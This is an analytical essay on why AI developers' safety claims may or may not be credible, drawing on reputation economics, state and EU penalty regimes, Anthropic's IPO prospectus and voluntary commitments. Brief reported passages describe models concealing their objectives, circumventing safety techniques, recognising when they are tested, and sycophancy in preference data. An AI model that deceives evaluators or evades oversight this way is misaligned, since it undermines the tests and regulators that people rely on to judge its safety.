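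Scharfstein and Stein described this kind of herding among financial advisers in 1990, and Ottaviani and Sørensen proved a general version in 2006. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) summarise the general result in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*. When experts care directly about how able the listener thinks they are, they slant their reports towards what the listener already believes, and fully honest reporting generally can't be sustained.

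Experts can also protect their reputations by saying less. In Davies's model, an expert can recommend an action outright or add a condition for taking it. For example, a developer might say that a model is safe, or that it is safe unless users can retrain it. Adding the condition improves the advice if the expert is competent, but it also lets the client learn about the expert's competence from the outcome. In one case covered by Davies's formulas, the condition raises the chance of a correct decision from 50 to 70 per cent. The expert keeps its job only if its reputation doesn't fall, so giving the better advice carries a 30 per cent risk of dismissal. If keeping the job is worth more than two thirds of the value of a correct decision, the expert leaves the condition out. Davies finds that a client can solve this by either guaranteeing the expert's job or ruling out keeping the expert on,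 because specific advice then can't affect whether the expert stays.

Hörner and Onuchic find that comparing experts can remove their incentive to slant their reports. In their model, a judge must choose between an expert who knows the truth and a "quack" who knows nothing about it. Both speakers want only to be chosen. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, and the judge has a reading of it that may be wrong by up to a fixed amount in either direction. Each speaker names a number. If only one of the numbers is compatible with the judge's reading, the judge picks the speaker who named it.

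When both numbers are compatible with the judge's reading, she has no evidence either way. If she then tossed a coin, the quack would name numbers near the middle, since those are most often compatible with her reading. In the best outcome for the judge, she favours the more extreme number just enough to cancel this advantage. The quack then gains nothing by staying near the middle, and the expert does best by telling the truth. With a reading that may be off by up to 0.5, the judge identifies the expert for certain 58 per cent of the time and picks correctly 79 per cent of the time overall. Hörner and Onuchic prove that a more elaborate debate between the two would not help her do better.

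Hörner and Onuchic apply this to raters who compare answers from two chatbots, only one of which has access to the relevant information. The result is encouraging, but it holds only if the judge rewards surprising answers to exactly the right degree. Real raters seem to favor unsurprising answers instead. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching users' existing beliefs do better in human preference data. Also, a developer that wants a permit gains from the judge believing a particular number, unlike the speakers in the model.

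### Customers who leave honest experts

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that concern for reputation can destroy a market. In its example, as Wolitzky sets it out, a mechanic serves a series of customers who each come once. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made but not which ones the cars needed.

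Suppose the right repair is worth 10 to the customer and the wrong one costs 20. Each new engine makes the mechanic look more dishonest, and after 100 in a row nobody will hire him. Now suppose an honest mechanic has replaced 99 engines and the next car really does need a new one. Replacing it would end his business, but a useless tune-up would prove that he is honest, because a dishonest mechanic would never do one. With these payoffs, he chooses the tune-up whenever δ is above 0.75.

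The customer can work this out too. She would get a tune-up whatever her car needed, which would leave her worse off on average, so she stays away. The mechanic therefore loses his business after 99 engines instead of 100. But then he has the same reason to do a needless tune-up after 98, so customers stop coming one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so nobody hires him in the first place, even if dishonest mechanics are very rare.

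This complete collapse depends on the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. Without it, some trade can survive, but the honest mechanic's average gain still shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 1. A safety consultancy could face the same problem if clients suspected it of recommending months of extra testing to increase its fees. It might pass a dangerous model just to show that it doesn't always ask for more work.

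Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, trace the problem to two features: customers are free to stay away, and everything the expert could do to attract them might also be read as a sign of dishonesty. Mechanics who always do the right repair, whatever the consequences for themselves, would help only if there were enough of them. With the payoffs above, customers are sure to keep coming if such mechanics make up more than a third of the total. A tiny number does not help unless dishonest mechanics are far rarer still.

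Letting customers see only recent repairs isn't a good solution either. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) finds that a long memory still ruins the market, a short one gives customers too little information to affect their choices, and no length in between works. Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can be avoided when customers also have long-run goals. A taxi company with many cars, for example, could keep using a mechanic even after he replaced several engines in a row, because it would benefit later from knowing whether he was honest. Similarly, a regulator that deals with the same evaluators year after year can tolerate a run of unwelcome reports.

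### Certifiers that depend on their clients

Credit rating agencies have long argued that they wouldn't risk their reputations to please one client. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet modeled this argument in *Rating the Raters* (2009) and found that it holds only if an agency earns enough of its income from business other than rating complex products.

For example, suppose a certifier assesses one AI model per period and collects a fee of 50 only if it approves the model. Three models in ten deserve approval, so an honest certifier earns an average of 15 per period in fees. It also earns 20 per period from routine work, and it would lose both incomes if it lost its reputation. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that future income is worth 315. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, the certifier expects to lose 63 by approving an unsafe model, which is more than the fee, so it stays honest.

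If the fee doubles to 100, the certifier's honest income rises to 50 per period and its expected loss from lying rises to 90. But the gain from lying is now 100, so the growth of the new business has made lying profitable even though the certifier's reputation is worth more than before. Mathis and colleagues also find that an agency that depends heavily on complex products is most lax when its reputation is at its best, since investors then believe whatever it says. A regulator should therefore look at where an evaluator's income comes from before relying on its reputation. The payment system in Gujarat removed this problem by paying auditors the same fee whatever they reported.

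### When rivals share the damage

Customers often can't tell one developer's safety claims from another's. When they catch one company lying, they may trust the whole industry less, including companies that had no part in the lie. Jean Tirole analysed reputations of this kind in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996).

Suppose five developers share a reputation, and an exposed lie costs the industry 180 in total, spread equally. The liar loses only 36, and the other 144 falls on its rivals, which does nothing to deter it. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, the liar expects to lose about 7, compared with 36 if it bore the whole loss of 180 itself. The more companies share the reputation, the weaker the penalty is for each.

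A brief wave of dishonesty can also leave a group with a bad reputation long after the dishonest members have gone. In Tirole's model, outsiders see only part of each member's own record and judge newcomers partly by the group's past. Newcomers who expect distrust whatever they do have less reason to behave well, and their behaviour then confirms the distrust. A brief campaign against dishonesty may therefore fail to repair the group's reputation.

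Rivals that stand to lose 144 have good reason to want the lie prevented, and might agree to inspect one another or fund a common evaluator. But once a company has lied, exposure would hurt them all, so a competitor that discovers the lie may prefer to keep quiet. It has a reason to speak up only if customers can tell the companies apart and will move their business from the liar to it.

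## What AI developers stand to lose from a false safety claim

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to publish its accounts when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Those accounts allow rough estimates of the amounts in the credibility condition for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. A false safety claim could plausibly be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to such a company, far more than the fines in the new state AI safety laws.

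### What a false claim could be worth

A developer gains from a false safety assurance mainly by releasing a model without waiting for more tests or stronger safeguards. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive usage and therefore revenue. The company also said that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier.

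Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16,956 million for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11,555 million in the second. If releasing a model now instead of three months later added 5 per cent to one quarter's revenue, or about $850 million, and half of that went on serving customers, the gain from a false claim, g, would be about $425 million. If the developer bore none of the harm and investigators proved one lie in five, the penalty would have to exceed about $2.1 billion to deter the lie. The 5 per cent is a guess, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million.

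Competition raises g because customers who would have waited for a late model can buy a rival's instead. The newsletter thezvi links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. Long contracts for computing power raise g further, because a developer that delays a model loses revenue while most of its costs continue. Rijo reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

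The stakes are higher still if AI speeds up AI research, since a small lead could then grow. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. A developer that believes this may see one release as deciding its future, so even the risk of losing a good reputation may not deter it from making a false safety claim.

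### How much of the harm the developer would bear

The people who run AI companies have some reason to fear an accident as much as anyone. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone who sincerely believes such an estimate has reason to fear being among the victims.

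Anthropic's founders also still own most of their shares. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the seven of them sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, worth about $2 billion at the offer price of $83. Estimates in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) put their combined wealth at about $140 billion. They would therefore lose heavily if a false safety claim were exposed and the share price fell, whereas a founder who had sold everything beforehand could profit from the claim.

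However, founders' shares expose them only to the company's losses, and most of the harm from an unsafe model could fall outside the company. Suppose a false claim raises the company's value by 1 per cent but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. A founder with $20 billion in shares gains $200 million and loses $20 million on average. Doubling the holding doubles both figures, so it doesn't make the false claim less attractive.

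The company's own share of the harm, a, depends on the size of the accident. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures thezvi quotes, so it could pay for an accident that did $1 billion of damage if the victims won in court. Damage of $10 trillion would exceed the company's market value of about $1.5 trillion, so the company could bear at most 15 per cent of it. Insurance wouldn't cover the rest. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

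Competition can also make a developer discount the harm. The credibility condition counts only the extra harm that follows from a false claim. A developer that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next month may think its own restraint would prevent very little. This belief weakens the deterrent even if it is wrong, and if every developer reasons this way, the danger is greater than any of them admits.

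A sense of mission can weaken or strengthen a developer's incentive to make a false safety claim. A developer that cares about the public counts more of the harm as its own. But if it also believes the world is safer when it stays ahead of less careful rivals, it counts staying ahead as a public benefit, which raises g.

Anthropic's legal structure gives its mission some force. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.

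These arrangements are weaker than they may sound. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance, so a member of the public injured by an unsafe model can't. The founders jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, and thezvi notes that together with employees they can overrule the trust. In thezvi's view, the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

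Anthropic didn't disclose its safety budget in the draft prospectus, but Wang and Soni note that safety work had accounted for about 6 per cent of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. This is weak evidence of the company's priorities, because it covers only one week and much safety research needs little computing power. The developer's share of the harm is probably well above zero for accidents it could be made to pay for, and much lower for the catastrophes that worry people most. Penalties therefore have to provide more of the incentive for honesty about those catastrophes.

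### State laws with million-dollar caps

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically about the safety of frontier AI. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish a safety framework and must not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

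Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to small ones too.

The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false, but the ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe but hardly tested it could still be liable, while one that tested carefully and missed something should not be. This resembles the negligence rule that Shavell studied, and it should keep careful developers from staying silent for fear of honest mistakes.

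"Catastrophic risk" covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The incident must also be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would usually fall outside this definition.

The same penalty applies if a large developer breaks its own framework, even if it meant to keep its promises when it made them. However, the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less or using vaguer words. The dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, shows how much can depend on the wording.

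Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it takes about 16 minutes to earn $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation. At the third-quarter rate, it takes about eight minutes. (Both times are calculated from the company's accounts.) If the chance that a lie is proved is one in five, a liar facing the maximum penalty would pay $200,000 on average, roughly one two-thousandth of the $425 million gain in the example.

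An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The changes cut the cap to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, removed whistleblower protection for contractors and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. For a company of Anthropic's size, the lower cap may matter less than the loss of the audits. A $10 million fine would have been less than three hours of first-half revenue, whereas audits could have exposed false claims that would otherwise go undetected.

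SB 53 still has some provisions that could help detect false claims. Developers must keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, and large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

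SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum as 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the penalty could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. This kind of cap rises as models become more expensive, whereas a fixed cap of $1 million deters a developer less as its revenue grows.

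New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed a version with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. From January 2027, the state's Attorney General will be able to sue large frontier developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports.

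Illinois's SB 315 takes up the idea of audits, which raise the chance of detection, q, rather than the size of the penalty. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 would cut the necessary penalty in the example from $2.1 billion to about $530 million, still far above a million-dollar fine. Audits help most when the principal learns the result before acting on the claim, because the claim then doesn't have to be credible on its own. The Gujarat experiment suggests that audits will also work better if the developer doesn't choose and pay the auditor.

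Supporters of small fines can reply that the fine is only part of what a developer would lose in such a case. If a court found that Anthropic had misled the public about safety, and its market value fell by 0.2 per cent as a result, shareholders would lose about $3 billion. Even at q = 0.2, the expected loss of $600 million would exceed the gain in the example. Whether customers and investors would react so strongly is unknown, and a company can often settle a case without admitting anything.

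### Europe's percentage of turnover

Since August 2026, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model if the Commission finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine in 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, so the maximum would be at least $1 billion, a thousand times California's cap. In the example, a $1 billion penalty would deter the lie if the chance of proving it were about 43 per cent or more. If the chance were one in five, the expected penalty would be $200 million, a little less than half the gain from lying.

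The Article's reference to misleading information is narrower than California's ban because it covers only incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that a provider supplies when the Commission formally asks for documents or information. A misleading blog post doesn't breach that rule by itself, although the conduct behind it might breach another of the Act's duties, such as the duty to assess and reduce serious risks. Because the rule covers incomplete information, a developer that drops the one test it expects its model to fail could be liable for leaving it out of an answer to the Commission, even if every sentence in the answer is true.

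The Commission is also better equipped than a private customer to detect a false claim. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. But 3 per cent is only the maximum fine, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine.

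### When small penalties add up

General consumer-protection law covers many safety claims that the AI statutes leave out. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) points out that Anthropic tells investors that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". A developer that told customers these effects were fully understood could face a deception claim, and no one would have to show a catastrophic risk.

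In California, the Attorney General and local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law. They have to show that a claim was likely to deceive the public, but they don't have to prove intent. Courts can count violations by the number of deceptive communications, so the total can exceed $1 million. In 2022, a state appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of violations and imposed $1,250 for each.

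How courts would count an AI developer's violations is uncertain. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, according to Rijo. One violation per large customer would make the maximum about $30 million. If a million ordinary users had received the same false claim and a court counted each one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Judges can set a much lower amount per violation, however, and the constitution forbids excessive fines. SB 53 leaves the same question open, so a developer that repeats one false statement in a framework, a model report and a letter to the state might have committed one violation or three.

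The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims throughout the United States. For a first offence, it generally obtains an order telling the company to stop, and it can then seek a little over $50,000 for each violation of that order. A company may therefore pay little for its first false safety claim, but it risks a larger penalty for any later claim that violates the order.

| Law | Who can act | What must be shown | Largest financial penalty |
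|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General | A materially false or misleading safety statement, not made reasonably and in good faith | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Attorney General | A false statement or a missing report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, including misleading answers to formal requests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
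| California's unfair competition law | Attorney General and local prosecutors | A claim likely to deceive the public | $2,500 per violation |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | A material claim that misleads reasonable consumers | Usually an order first, then about $50,000 per violation |

A court order can cost far more than a fine. Suppose a model brings in half of Anthropic's revenue, and a court stops its sale for a month while the company corrects its safety claims. At the third-quarter rate, the company would lose about $2.8 billion in revenue. SB 53 provides only for fines, but it leaves other legal remedies in place, so the Attorney General could also seek an order under the unfair competition law. In Europe, the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Judges and regulators may hesitate to do this when thousands of businesses depend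 on the model, so the threat is less credible for the most successful developers.

Making a liar repay its profits also changes the calculation. If a developer caught lying must return the gain, g, as well as pay the penalty, it keeps the gain only when nobody proves the lie. The credibility condition becomes

qF + aL ≥ (1 − q)g

In the running example, with g = 100, q = 0.2 and a developer that bears a tenth of the harm of 300, repayment lowers the necessary penalty from 350 to 250. If investigators proved half of all lies and the developer bore none of the harm, repayment would lower it from 200 to 100. Repayment is a useful supplement only when detection is good. Courts would also have to work out how much of a developer's revenue came from the false claim, which is much harder for a general-purpose model than for a fake medicine.

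### What changes when the listener is an investor

Securities law carries a much larger penalty for misleading statements, but it protects people who buy shares rather than people whom an unsafe model might injure. Before a US company first offers shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contained a materially false claim when it took effect, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company knew about the problem. Directors, people who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show they took reasonable care.

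Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that its registration had taken effect and that it was offering 980 million shares at $83 each. Section 11 limits total damages to the total offering price, about $81.3 billion. If exposure of a false safety claim pushed the shares 10 per cent below $83, buyers could claim up to about $8.1 billion, more than 8,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

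The threat is smaller than that comparison suggests. Section 11 measures the loss from the offering price, even for investors who later paid more. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, so they would have to fall almost 15 per cent from that price before anyone had a Section 11 loss. The company can also reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall. Most securities cases that survive early challenges settle for a small fraction of the possible damages.

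The share price also doesn't measure harm to the public. If an unsafe model injured many people but the company's profits held up, investors would have little to sue over. If AI killed everyone, no court would be left to collect the penalty, and thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically.

Statements outside the registration statement come under a different rule, Rule 10b-5. It lets investors sue if they traded on a misleading statement in a blog post, an interview or a system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model). But they must prove that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless, and that the deception caused their loss. Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq, many more people could bring such a claim, though customers and members of the public who never bought shares still can't.

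### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. Nolan reports that the company warned in it that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure how well its models are aligned with human intentions "may decline as a result". In the September draft that Wang and Soni read, it said that models may know when they are being tested, and called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety.

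These admissions are useful to a regulator because they mean that a clean test result for an Anthropic model deserves less confidence than the same result for a model that can't recognise a test. A developer could have made its safety assurances look stronger by hiding this limitation.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company also made positive claims, describing strict guardrails and controlled-access programmes designed to block misuse. One well-documented failure could disprove a claim that a safeguard blocks misuse. A claim that it is "designed to" block misuse is easier to defend, because it is false only if the company never designed the safeguard for that purpose.

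Opinions are also hard to challenge. Wang and Soni quote Anthropic's statement that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. Investors would therefore have to find out what Anthropic's managers believed or knew, the same difficulty that Sobel's weather forecaster illustrates.

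Anthropic's executives have been blunter outside the prospectus. Amodei warned in September that AI might within six to 12 months be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the prospectus excerpts that journalists quote, Anthropic says only that autonomous systems "could" cause large-scale harm, and gives no date or probability. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

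Anthropic's public and investor messages also differ on the pace of development. Amodei published an essay in September calling for the industry to pace the frontier, and Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days later. According to thezvi, the company makes clear in the S-1 that it will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The two positions are consistent, since a call for collective restraint isn't a promise to stop alone. But someone who had heard only Amodei's call might have expected more restraint than the company told investors to expect.

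Rijo reports that Amendment No. 1, filed on 2 November, made one warning more specific by adding that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for matching safeguards to what its models can do. The company may have revised its estimates or become more careful. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission often ask companies to substantiate claims or expand on risks, but that not every change between drafts results from such a request.

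Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the registration took effect, added a price range and number of shares and repeated the description of the company's public-benefit duty and trust. The cover states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, so investors' main protection is the threat of a lawsuit.

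### Why it pays to list every danger

The longest part of Anthropic's safety disclosure is in its "risk factors", the section of a prospectus that lists what could go wrong. This section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Securities law gives companies a strong reason to list such risks, whatever they privately think of the dangers.

Suppose a company thinks a danger has a 2 per cent chance of materialising, and expects to pay investors $5 billion if that happens and the prospectus didn't mention it. Leaving the danger out then costs $100 million on average. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, mentioning the danger is worthwhile as long as doing so lowers the share price by less than about 0.007 per cent. If the danger never materialises, the warning creates almost no legal costs, because nobody sues over a disaster that didn't happen.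 Claiming that the danger is under control, however, adds to the company's liability if things go wrong.

A developer with a dangerous model and one with a fairly safe model will therefore both warn of catastrophe, which is a pooling outcome. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

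Warnings about AI are also unusual because they can attract investors. A statement that models may soon greatly accelerate research alarms a safety regulator, but a shareholder may read it as a forecast of growth. Anthropic had planned to sell shares at $70 to $78, and after weeks of headlines about human extinction, it sold them at $83. The price might have been higher without the warnings, but they didn't frighten investors away.

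The list still has some value. US courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already materialised, as happened to Facebook over the misuse of its users' data. A company that has had a serious safety incident therefore risks a lawsuit if it writes only that one "could" occur. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do. Specific facts like these are more informative than general warnings, because a company without such incidents would have no reason to mention them.

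Critics and defenders of the filing disagree mostly about what should follow from the warnings. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that its capabilities could outpace safety. In the company's favour, Wang and Soni write that few if any companies have warned investors that their technology might cause human extinction, and The New Republic acknowledges that Anthropic has invested heavily in trying to make its AI safe. Anthropic also supported SB 53, which can penalise the company for its own safety statements.

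A regulator can learn more from Anthropic's prospectus by looking for specific statements that would expose the company to liability if they were false. It could also ask Anthropic to state, in a document that carries the same liability, which dangerous capabilities it tested for, which tests its models failed and which safeguards were working on a given date. The company would then have to either vouch for its safety work or visibly decline to do so.

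## How AI developers' safety pledges and assurances have held up

Besides risking fines, a frontier developer can make a promise that would be embarrassing to break, spend money on safety or hold back a product. Any of these is evidence of good faith if a less careful developer would not have been willing to do it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies an international relations theory to AI. The theory explains how governments convince each other that a threat or promise is serious, and it distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) separates them by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next.

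| Signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often in stages | No | Continuing checks on AI systems, or on how data centres use their chips |
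| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

A penalty for misrepresentation is a tying-hands cost, because an honest developer incurs it only if someone makes a mistake. A reducible cost works like a deposit that the sender gets back for good behaviour.

Some of the AI examples may cost a company less than they seem to. A developer needs testing facilities anyway to make a product that works. Interpretability research may improve a developer's products whether or not the developer keeps its safety promises, in which case the cost isn't reducible in Quek's sense. CSET itself warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments.

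Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017 to test how convincing each signal is. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z didn't withdraw from a disputed territory. Each participant then learned about one kind of cost attached to the threat, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly", and rated the chance that X would carry out its threat from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

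| Signal | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four signals, a small cost was no more convincing than no cost. Quek suggests that people take a weak signal as a sign that the sender wouldn't pay for a stronger one. Only the cost that X could recover by keeping its word raised credibility both when it was small and when it was large.

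Quek concludes that every kind of signal can improve credibility if the cost is high, but the evidence for installment costs is weak. An installment cost of 10 was significantly more convincing than a cost of 2 (p = 0.04), but not significantly more convincing than no cost (p = 0.147). The ratings at zero cost range from 3.11 to 4.45, although a costless threat should be equally believable in all four experiments. The wording probably affected the answers, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The participants judged an imaginary threat of war, so the results only suggest how people might judge a company's promise.

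A deposit would also secure the penalty against the developer's bankruptcy, which a fine can't do. In the running example, a developer that bears a tenth of the harm needs to face a penalty of 350, but it may be bankrupt by the time anyone proves its claim false. Depositing 350 when it makes the claim would set the money aside in advance. The deposit would have to earn interest. Otherwise, at 5 per cent a year, an honest developer would lose about 55 in interest over three years, more than half the value of a permit worth 100. The regulator would still have to discover the lie.

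Because of that last difficulty, researchers began to ask developers for statements that outsiders could check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in 2020 by Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors, called for "verifiable claims", which are precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. For example, "an outside team tested this model for a month before release" is verifiable, unlike "we take safety seriously". The paper recommended outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, shared records of incidents and better logs of what AI systems do. In the credibility condition, these measures mostly raise q.

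### What companies did after promising the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and publish their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their promises.

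The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that closely followed the original wording. For example, the promise to prioritise research on societal risks became four questions, about whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, advanced privacy and protected children. A company scored 1 on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if the researchers found no such evidence.

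The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They averaged 17 per cent here, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

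A company that scored zero didn't necessarily break its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish what they did, and some may have had good security reasons not to describe their defences. Others largely don't develop models themselves and had few weights to protect. A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves, so a company could raise its score by writing more about its work.

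The study is better evidence of how hard the commitments were to check than of which companies kept them. A company that ignored the promise to protect its weights could look the same as one that kept it without saying so. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, and nobody was assigned to monitor them, so they added very little to either q or F.

The commitments were also loose in scope. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, so a company that never overtook its rivals might never have released a model covered by it. The version for companies that joined in September applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. Companies could also publish a report six months later explaining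 what they had done and whether they would have done it without the commitments.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause development if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities before the company had suitable safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

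Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes another reason, given by Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a dangerous capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

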